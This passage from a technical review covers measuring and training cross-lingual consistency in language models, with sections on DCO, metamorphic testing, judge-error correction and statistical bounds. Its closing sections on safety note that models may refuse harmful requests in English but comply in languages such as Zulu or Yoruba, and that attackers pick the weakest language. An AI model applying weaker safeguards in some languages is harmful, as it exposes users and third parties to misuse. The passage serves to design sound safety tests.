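$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, R(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The formula multiplies each answer's probabilities in the two languages and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives 1992, the correct founding year of Kreeda Bharti, with probability 0.9 in Hindi and 0.25 in Hebrew, and otherwise says 1986. With $\beta = 1$ and perfect translation, the products are $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ for 1992 and $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$ for 1986. After rescaling, 1992 has probability 0.75 in both languages. The model is now usually right in Hebrew, though it is a little less certain in Hindi than before.

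The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct. If the model had strongly favored 1986 in Hebrew, giving 1992 a probability of only 0.05, the formula would give 1992 a probability of 0.32 in both languages, and the model's correct answer in Hindi would become wrong. The method raises accuracy only if models tend to be more confident when they are right. Liu and colleagues checked this for Qwen 2.5 14B on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions. The entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread, averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Computing $\pi^*$ directly from the original model's probabilities gave an accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English, its best language.

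Training a model to minimise the objective directly would mean drawing fresh answers from it at every step, which is slow. DCO avoids this because the formula already gives the target:

1. Take a question in two languages, with a list of candidate answers in both.
2. Use the original model to score every candidate in both languages, and calculate the target $\log \rho + \beta \log R$ for each. With ready-made translation pairs, $R$ is just the model's probability for the translated candidate.
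3. Adjust the new model until its own scores are as close as possible to the targets, measured by the sum of the absolute differences.

The training data need parallel questions and candidates but no gold answers.

### The trade-off between English and Swahili

Each language has its own $\beta$, and Liu and colleagues require the two to multiply to one. To see why, suppose translation is perfect, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the original probabilities of an answer in the two languages. The targets are then proportional to $\rho_1 \rho_2^{\beta_1}$ and $\rho_2 \rho_1^{\beta_2}$. If $\beta_1 \beta_2 = 1$, raising the first expression to the power $\beta_2$ gives the second, so both languages rank the candidate answers in the same order.

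A large $\beta$ for English moves the English answers towards the Swahili ones, while a small $\beta$ barely changes them. Liu and colleagues tried three settings on MMMLU. The accuracy columns show changes in percentage points, and RankC is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Setting | $\beta$ for English | $\beta$ for Swahili | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | – | 49.4 |
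| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| English follows Swahili | 10 | 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
| Swahili follows English | 0.1 | 10 | about the same | +4.2 | 56.6 |

The setting with the highest RankC is the worst for users in both languages, but anyone who tuned the method on consistency alone would pick it. Letting the Swahili answers follow the English ones is clearly better here, but it would not be for questions the model answers better in Swahili.

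In theory, an ideally trained model would rank the candidates identically in both languages and score 100 in all three settings. The real models in the table stayed below 60 on questions they hadn't trained on. For comparison, two unrelated rankings of four options would average about 38.

### Which method works best?

The September comparison ran the methods on the same questions with three open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B. The questions came from BMLAMA, where the model completes a sentence with a fact, and from two multiple-choice tests, MMMLU and XCSQA (common sense). The comparison also included INCLINE, a method that doesn't retrain the model. INCLINE learns a matrix for each layer that moves the model's internal state for another language towards its state for English, and applies these matrices while the model answers.

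The table gives the smallest and largest changes, in points, over all the combinations of model, test and training set-up.

| Method | Change in RankC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | −15.7 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +0.1 |
| Prefer the English answer | −7.9 to +21.0 | −13.4 to +18.1 |
| CALM | +0.1 to +2.4 | −0.6 to +2.1 |
| DCO | +6.2 to +20.4 | −0.4 to +19.6 |

DCO improved RankC in all 18 settings and almost never reduced accuracy. Training toward the English answer worked very well for Qwen on BMLAMA but badly on multiple choice, probably because on BMLAMA the model learns to prefer one named thing to another, such as Rome to Paris, while on multiple choice it learns only to prefer "B" to "C".

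Readers have reason to discount DCO's lead somewhat, because three of the five researchers who ran the comparison had helped develop DCO, and because DCO trains a model on almost exactly what RankC measures.

von Rad and colleagues, who had no part in developing DCO, tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models. OLMo 2 learned mostly from English text and Qwen 2.5 from many languages. They trained on multiple-choice questions from PolyFact, their own set of facts, and measured RankC on it. They also measured accuracy on KLAR, Wang and colleagues' set of facts, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The table shows changes in points, with KLAR results for the languages used in training.

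| Training method | OLMo 2, RankC | OLMo 2, free answers | Qwen 2.5, RankC | Qwen 2.5, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, each language separately | −0.6 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Prefer answers that match English (CM-Align) | +1.6 | +11.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| Reward for right answers in all languages | −0.1 | +8.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

DCO again had the best RankC score, but on free-form answers, which are closer to ordinary use, it came third for OLMo and last for Qwen. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which helps little when there is no list to choose from.

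The reward in the last row is their own method. The model answers each question eight times in 12 languages. It earns a point for each right answer and a bonus point for getting all 12 right, and loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options. This method does need gold answers. They examined OLMo with the logit lens before and after this training. Before training, on a question in Spanish, the model had "London" near the top in its later layers but failed to produce "Londres". After training, the Spanish form overtook the English one. Wang and colleagues described this same failure, and training repaired it here, at least in the examples shown.

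When von Rad and colleagues trained both models further on parallel translations of talks, accuracy on KLAR fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 points for Qwen.

Even after the best training, the models were far from giving the same answer in every language. Qwen answered 5.3% of the PolyFact questions correctly in all 12 languages before training, and 11.8% after training with DCO.

### Consistency gained by collapse

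A model can become more consistent by getting worse. In an extreme case from the September comparison, INCLINE's matrices were fitted on BMLAMA and Aya was then tested on MMMLU. RankC rose by 26.5 points, more than any training method achieved in the study, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level of chance.

The model had started to choose nearly the same option letter every time, regardless of the question or language. This consistency is as meaningless as that of a model that refuses every request, but it is harder to notice because each answer on its own looks like an ordinary attempt.

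The collapse is obvious from accuracy, but a partial one would be harder to see. If training made a model choose "A" whenever it was unsure, RankC would rise but accuracy might hardly change, because the model was already guessing on those questions. Counting how often the model picks each letter before and after training would reveal this, as would shuffling the options.

### Does the gain carry over to other questions?

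Liu and colleagues report strong transfer. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B with DCO on just 390 questions about high-school microeconomics and tested it on other MMMLU subjects:

| Subject tested | Change in RankC | Change in accuracy outside English |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | +10.9 | +3.8 |
| Medical genetics | +10.3 | +7.0 |
| High-school mathematics | +11.3 | +6.8 |
| College mathematics | +11.4 | +12.4 |

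The September comparison found much less. Models trained with DCO on BMLAMA hardly changed on MMMLU, in either consistency or accuracy. Training on XCSQA raised RankC on MMMLU by 4.0 to 7.2 points, but training directly on MMMLU raised it by 7.3 to 12.1.

Both results can be true, because the subjects within MMMLU have more in common than separate datasets do. All the MMMLU subjects have the same layout, the same kind of translation and the same four answer letters. XCSQA uses those letters plus a fifth, but has different questions, and BMLAMA shares neither the letters nor the questions. The gains shrink from MMMLU to XCSQA to BMLAMA, which suggests that much of what models learn from DCO concerns the format.

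Suppose a model tends to choose "A" when a question is in Hindi and "C" when it is in Korean. Training with DCO on microeconomics would weaken both preferences, making the model more consistent and more accurate in anatomy and mathematics without teaching it anything about either subject. The training would not help on BMLAMA, which has no answer letters. Weaker letter preferences would also explain the jump in college mathematics, which is hard to explain as knowledge carried over from microeconomics. This is a hypothesis, since neither study reports how often the models chose each letter.

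Elhady and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward agreement on mathematics problems. They started from 1,000 English questions without the answers. The model translated each question into ten languages and answered it 32 times in every language. The reward for an answer $y$ was

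$$\log \hat{q}(y),$$

where $\hat{q}(y)$ is the share of all the answers, in all the languages, that equal $y$. Common answers therefore earn more.

Training that rewarded agreement between languages raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average score on MGSM, the translated set of school problems, from 55.2% to 76.9%. A 7B model trained only in Bengali and French improved by an average of 18.2 points in the other languages. The 14B model gained less on three other tests of mathematics and science, between 3.4 and 6.2 points. When Elhady and colleagues used only the English answers as the target, the 7B model did about as well (61.0%, against 59.6% for all languages together). Rewarding agreement only within each language gave 48.8%, so most of the gain depended on comparing languages.

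The starting scores look too low, though. Before training, the 7B model scored 40.2% in Spanish, 49.2% in Chinese and 54.8% in Thai, a strange order for a Chinese model. Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for the same model on similar problems in Chinese. Scoring faults once caused most of the gap on this test, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to put its answer where the scoring program checks for it, which would be of little benefit to Spanish speakers.

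### What happens to answers that should differ?

Multiplying the probabilities from two languages makes sense when a question has one correct answer. Suppose a model says that diners should tip with probability 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Japanese. By DCO's formula, with both weights at one, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.69$$

in both languages, and the model now usually tells people in Japan to tip. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures.

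In practice, developers would train on questions with fixed answers, but the effect could spread to questions whose answers depend on place. *A Systematic Evaluation* tested this by training models on BMLAMA, MMMLU or XCSQA and then giving them such questions from GeoMLAMA and BLEnD with the country names removed.

On GeoMLAMA, DCO and the English-preferring method did not systematically lower accuracy, which rose in some settings and fell in others. The few moderate drops with DCO included one of 2.6 points. INCLINE lost 11 to 15 points when fitted on BMLAMA, but it had also lowered accuracy on ordinary facts.

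The most direct check used only questions whose correct answers differ between two languages. For English and Chinese, DCO changed accuracy by less than a point in either language. Preferring the English answer lowered accuracy in Chinese by 1.5 points. In Persian, accuracy rose slightly with both methods, but it started at only 15.8% on 60 questions, so there was little cultural knowledge to lose. The check covered only one model, Qwen 2.5, trained on one dataset.

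The researchers trained a simple classifier that could tell place-dependent questions from the rest, using either the words alone or the models' internal states. They suggest that training on one kind may therefore barely affect the other, which would explain why there was so little damage. The damage may also have been small because DCO hardly changed the answers. Its gains carried over poorly to any new dataset, and on GeoMLAMA it raised RankC by four points at most. If developers find a way to make consistency training generalise better, the risk to cultural knowledge may grow.

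Results on BLEnD, where the models wrote free answers about everyday life, give some reason to take that risk seriously. After DCO, answers in different languages became slightly more similar, but accuracy outside English fell in six of the nine combinations of model and training set, usually by about half a point or less. The two larger losses were both in Gemma 3, which dropped 2.2 points after training on BMLAMA and 4.3 after training on XCSQA. Its English accuracy fell by about one point each time.

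Greater similarity could mean that the models gave American answers in more languages, or only that they phrased their answers more alike. The scores don't show which happened. Someone would have to read Gemma's wrong answers and check whether they had become correct answers for a different country.

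## How can the requirement be written so that a failure means something?

A model that makes no mistakes can still break the rule of one answer in every language. It gives different answers about a *jiujiu* (Chinese for a mother's brother) and an uncle, and about tipping when asked in Japanese and in English. Conflicting answers are therefore weak evidence of a fault until the test builder has ruled out the innocent explanations. The test builder can rule out most of these in advance by adding conditions to the requirement.

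### One condition at a time

The original rule covers everything a user could ask, including requests for a poem, where two good answers can have nothing in common. We can instead limit the rule to a stated set of questions $Q$, such as when each organisation listed in Wikidata was founded. This removes false alarms from questions with no fixed answer. It also lets us interpret a failure rate of, say, 4%, because we know which questions it covers.

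The question should also state the place, which removes the false alarm about tipping and is needed in safety tests too. In the government institutes' joint exercise, Vij and colleagues judged the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts then no longer tested for misuse. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but is still in force in Britain, so a model could rightly agree to reproduce it in Canada and refuse in Britain.

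The third condition is that the rule applies only to translation pairs that bilingual reviewers have approved without seeing the model's answers. This removes mistranslations and also mismatched rows, which Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram found when they screened collections of parallel text for *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026). Five collections paired each language only with English, so the same row in the Hindi and Bengali files held unrelated sentences. A sixth stored its languages in different orders, and matching by row number would have paired only half the items. Screening also changes what a test covers. The check that Zhou and colleagues used removed most requests about chemical and biological harm, so their results are little evidence about such requests. Test builders should publish what they removed and redefine $Q$ as what is left.

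Fourth, the requirement should include a rule for when two answers agree, written before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" may count as a contradiction. The rule can differ by type of question. It can require an exact match for founding years, but treat either nationality as matching the other for someone with two passports.

The last condition allows for disagreement between repeated runs in the same language. Mukherjee and colleagues had models plan tasks by listing the tools they would use at each step. They ran every task twice in each language and scored how similar the plans were, with 1 meaning identical. For four large models at a temperature of 0.5, two plans in the same language scored 0.70 on average, and two plans in different languages scored 0.60. Most of the difference between plans in different languages therefore also appeared when the language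 stayed the same.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve this. Same-language similarity rose only to 0.84, while similarity across languages stayed at 0.61. The gap more than doubled, although nothing about the languages had changed, and the ranking of the four models by the size of their gap almost reversed. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compare models by dividing cross-language similarity by same-language similarity. Whichever method a test builder prefers, it makes sense to test at the temperature users get and to publish both similarity figures. For political questions, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares shifts between languages with the variation across four runs in each language.

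### The requirement in symbols

Write $d(x,y)$ for the probability that an answer to $x$ and a separately drawn answer to $y$ disagree under the written rule. Then $d(x,x)$ is the repeat disagreement for $x$. The excess disagreement between the two languages is

$$E(x,y) = d(x,y) - \frac{d(x,x) + d(y,y)}{2},$$

and the conditional requirement is

$$\forall q \in Q\;\; \forall p \in P_q\;\; \forall (x,y) \in V_{q,p}:\quad E(x,y) \le \varepsilon.$$

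Here $P_q$ is the set of places that question $q$ might be about, $V_{q,p}$ is the set of approved translation pairs that ask $q$ about place $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If a question has the same answer everywhere, $P_q$ contains only "anywhere".

Suppose the agreement rule sorts answers into groups that don't overlap, and let $\pi_x(a)$ be the probability that an answer to $x$ falls into group $a$. Two answers agree with probability $\sum_a \pi_x(a)\,\pi_y(a)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

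$$E(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\pi_x(a) - \pi_y(a)\big)^2.$$

The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives each answer equally often in both languages. Random variation that is the same in both languages no longer counts against the model.

Squaring makes moderate differences look small, so the tolerance has to be strict. If the model gives the correct year with probability 0.9 in Hindi and 0.75 in Hebrew, the excess is only 0.0225, though wrong answers are 2.5 times as common in Hebrew. Accuracy in each language should also be reported with the result, because a model that gives the same wrong answers in every language still passes.

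Measuring $E$ for one pair takes many answers, but two answers per question in each language are enough to estimate the average $E$ over a whole test.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers have long used rules of this kind to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gave the method its name. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard, but if the network has no one-way links, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program gives two different lengths, it has a fault.

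In another example, a faulty program solves a set of three equations correctly, so its answer doesn't reveal the fault. When the tester swaps the order of two equations, which can't change the solution, the program reports that there is no solution.

A metamorphic relation for a program $f$ has the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big),$$

where $R_i$ relates the inputs and $R_o$ the outputs. If $R_i$ is "is a translation of" and $R_o$ is "means the same", this is the original requirement of cross-lingual consistency. It is a 2-safety property, so two outputs are enough to show a violation.

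According to *SemMT* (2020), Pesu and colleagues were the first to apply the method to machine translation. Later tests mostly change part of a sentence and check that the rest of the translation stays much the same. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) replaces single words and looks for unexpected changes in sentence structure. From 200 English sentences, it found 64 faults in Google Translate and 70 in Bing's translator, and about 70% of its top-ranked reports were real errors. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) places the same phrase in two contexts and requires the distance between its translations to stay below a threshold.

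*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the largest study of its kind on language models. It ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations such as "paraphrasing the input should not change the answer". The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults.

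The false alarms had much the same causes as those in translation tests. Most often, the program that rewrote the input changed its meaning, as when it misspelled "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul". In other cases, the answers agreed but the scoring program didn't recognise this.

Rerunning a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by faulty rewriting. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. Of the real faults they had checked by hand, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms from faulty rewriting. A badly rewritten or mistranslated question has the same flaw in every run. Repetition deals with random variation, but someone still has to check the translations.

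Passing doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, either. In about 27% of all the tests, the model satisfied the relation even though its answer to the original input was wrong.

Despite the false alarms, the method is useful for tracking changes. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends running the same relations whenever a developer changes the model or its instructions, and checking whether the failure rate changes. The mistranslations in a fixed set of pairs are the same each time, so a rise from 18% to 25% probably comes from the developer's change.

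### From 180 flags to a failure rate

Reviewing every translation is expensive, so a test builder may prefer to run the test first and check a sample afterwards. Suppose a model answers 1,000 translation pairs, once in each language, and a model judge flags 180 pairs as contradictory. Bilingual auditors check 100 of the flagged pairs, chosen at random:

| What the auditors find | Audited pairs | Estimate for all 180 flagged | Share of all 1,000 pairs (%) |
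|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 25 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Judge error | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Place-dependent question | 15 | 27 | 2.7 |
| Real contradiction | 50 | 90 | 9.0 |

The judge's raw figure of 18% was twice the estimated rate of real contradictions. The estimate is uncertain because another 1,000 pairs might have produced more or fewer flags, and because the auditors checked only some of the flagged pairs. Its standard error combines the two:

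$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{1000} + 0.18^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.011.$$

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 11%. Auditing all 180 flagged pairs would narrow it only slightly.

Suppose the model also answers 1,000 questions twice in the same language, 500 in each language, and careful checking finds real contradictions in 4% of the pairs. A model that treated the two languages identically would then have contradicted itself on about 40 of the original 1,000 pairs. The excess due to language is about 5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.5. People who compare answers in the two languages will find contradictions 9% of the time, but fixing the language problem completely would remove only about half of them.

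The estimate also assumes that the judge missed no contradictions among the 820 pairs it didn't flag. Suppose the auditors check 100 of these at random and find three contradictions. That suggests about 25 among the 820, which raises the total from 9% to about 11.5%. Even if they found none, there could still be as many as about 24 (at 95% confidence). The unflagged pairs will also include mistranslations that happened to get matching answers. If the test builder discards faulty pairs only from the flagged group, the remaining set will still contain pairs that nobody has checked.

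A cheaper option is to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct later results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula for this. If the judge flags a share $f$ of pairs, catches a share $s_1$ of real contradictions and correctly passes a share $s_0$ of all other pairs, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{f + s_0 - 1}{s_0 + s_1 - 1}.$$

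The numbers above imply $s_1 \approx 0.79$ and $s_0 \approx 0.90$, which again gives a true rate of about 11.5%. But suppose the judge also flags 18% of pairs in another language, where it is stricter and $s_0$ is only 0.85. The true rate there would be about 5%, and reusing the old error rates would give more than double that.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated what happens when those rates vary. When they used one set of error rates for all four AI agents, the ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts. Having humans check a random sample of each agent's results kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. Judges are often stricter in some languages than in others, so each language needs its own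 human-checked sample.

Random selection is essential, because auditors who pick the most striking cases will find too many real contradictions. Ameur and colleagues require every item to have a known chance of selection above zero. They also warn against two common shortcuts:

- Treating related items as independent. If the 1,000 pairs are really 100 questions in ten language combinations, one obscure fact can cause ten failures, and the true interval is wider than the formula suggests.
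- Checking the interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. In simulations that recalculated a 95% interval after every item, the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs.

The auditors make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against fallible people show how often the judge agrees with them, which isn't quite the same as how often it is right. Having two people audit some of the same pairs would at least show how often they differ.

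### What a clean result shows

Suppose instead that a test uses 300 pairs drawn at random from $Q$, and careful checking finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of this is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If the model failed on more than about 1% of pairs, a sample this size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound stays at zero when no failures appear, so the result is consistent with both a perfect model and one that fails on 0.9% of pairs.

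The bound holds only for questions drawn from $Q$ in the same way, in the same languages, and for the same version of the model. If $Q$ consists of questions about founding years, the result can't be extended to medical advice. The bound also doesn't apply when someone searches for failures, because that person won't choose questions at random. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 contradictions in a million questions.

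Ruling out failures altogether would require proving that the model meets the requirement even on questions nobody has tested. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing methods for proving properties of neural networks don't scale to large language models and need access to parameters that many companies keep private.

Stating what to prove is a more basic obstacle, and better methods wouldn't remove it. Nobody has a formal description of "sensible questions about organisations, in Hebrew". One could try to prove that $M(x) \equiv M(\tau(x))$ for every string $x$, where $\tau$ is a translation program, but $\tau$ is itself a learned system that makes mistakes. When $\tau$ translates "how many are not in the Girl Scouts" as "how many are in the Girl Scouts", a model that answers both versions correctly would violate the theorem.

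If the list of approved pairs is finite and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, running every pair shows whether the model meets the requirement on that list. For larger sets, Chaudhary and colleagues replace "for every question" with a probability over a precisely defined set of prompts, which they estimate from independent random samples. In one case, they conclude with 95% confidence that a small Qwen model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a specified set of adversarial prompts.

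### One-sided rules for safety

For harmful requests, a difference matters much more in one direction than in the other. Refusing in English but helping in Zulu leaves a loophole, while in the reverse case the problem is the English reply. So the safety rule can be one-sided, and require that the model is never less cautious than in a reference language. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the model refuses request $x$, and let $x_0$ be the version in the reference language. For every harmful request,

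$$\rho(x) \ge \rho(x_0) - \varepsilon.$$

A model that refuses everything in Zulu meets this rule, so harmless requests need a rule in the opposite direction:

$$\rho(x) \le \rho(x_0) + \varepsilon.$$

Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests because a model that follows instructions badly in some language may simply behave erratically there. In their results, Qwen refused too few harmful requests and too many harmless ones in Yoruba. Training it only to refuse more would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

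The rules should apply to each request separately, because opposite conflicts can cancel out in the totals, as they did for Cantonese in the joint exercise.

A one-sided rule is also weak if the model does poorly in the reference language. On privacy, both models in that exercise did better in some other languages than in English, so with English as the reference, those languages could get worse and still pass. A minimum standard that applies in every language, including the reference, prevents this.

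Safety results should include the score for the worst language as well as the average. The average is the expected result for a user whose language is picked at random, but an attacker will use the language with the weakest safeguards.

The lowest score across languages is partly bad luck, though. If a model's true refusal rate is 95% in every one of 12 languages and the test has 100 requests in each, the lowest score will typically be about 91%. Retesting the lowest-scoring language on new requests shows whether the gap is real.

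A promise about every language also takes more data than a promise about one. If a model handles 300 requests in each of 12 languages without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1% in a given language, but only below about 1.8% in all 12 at once. The test gives no bound for languages outside the 12, which an attacker could also use.
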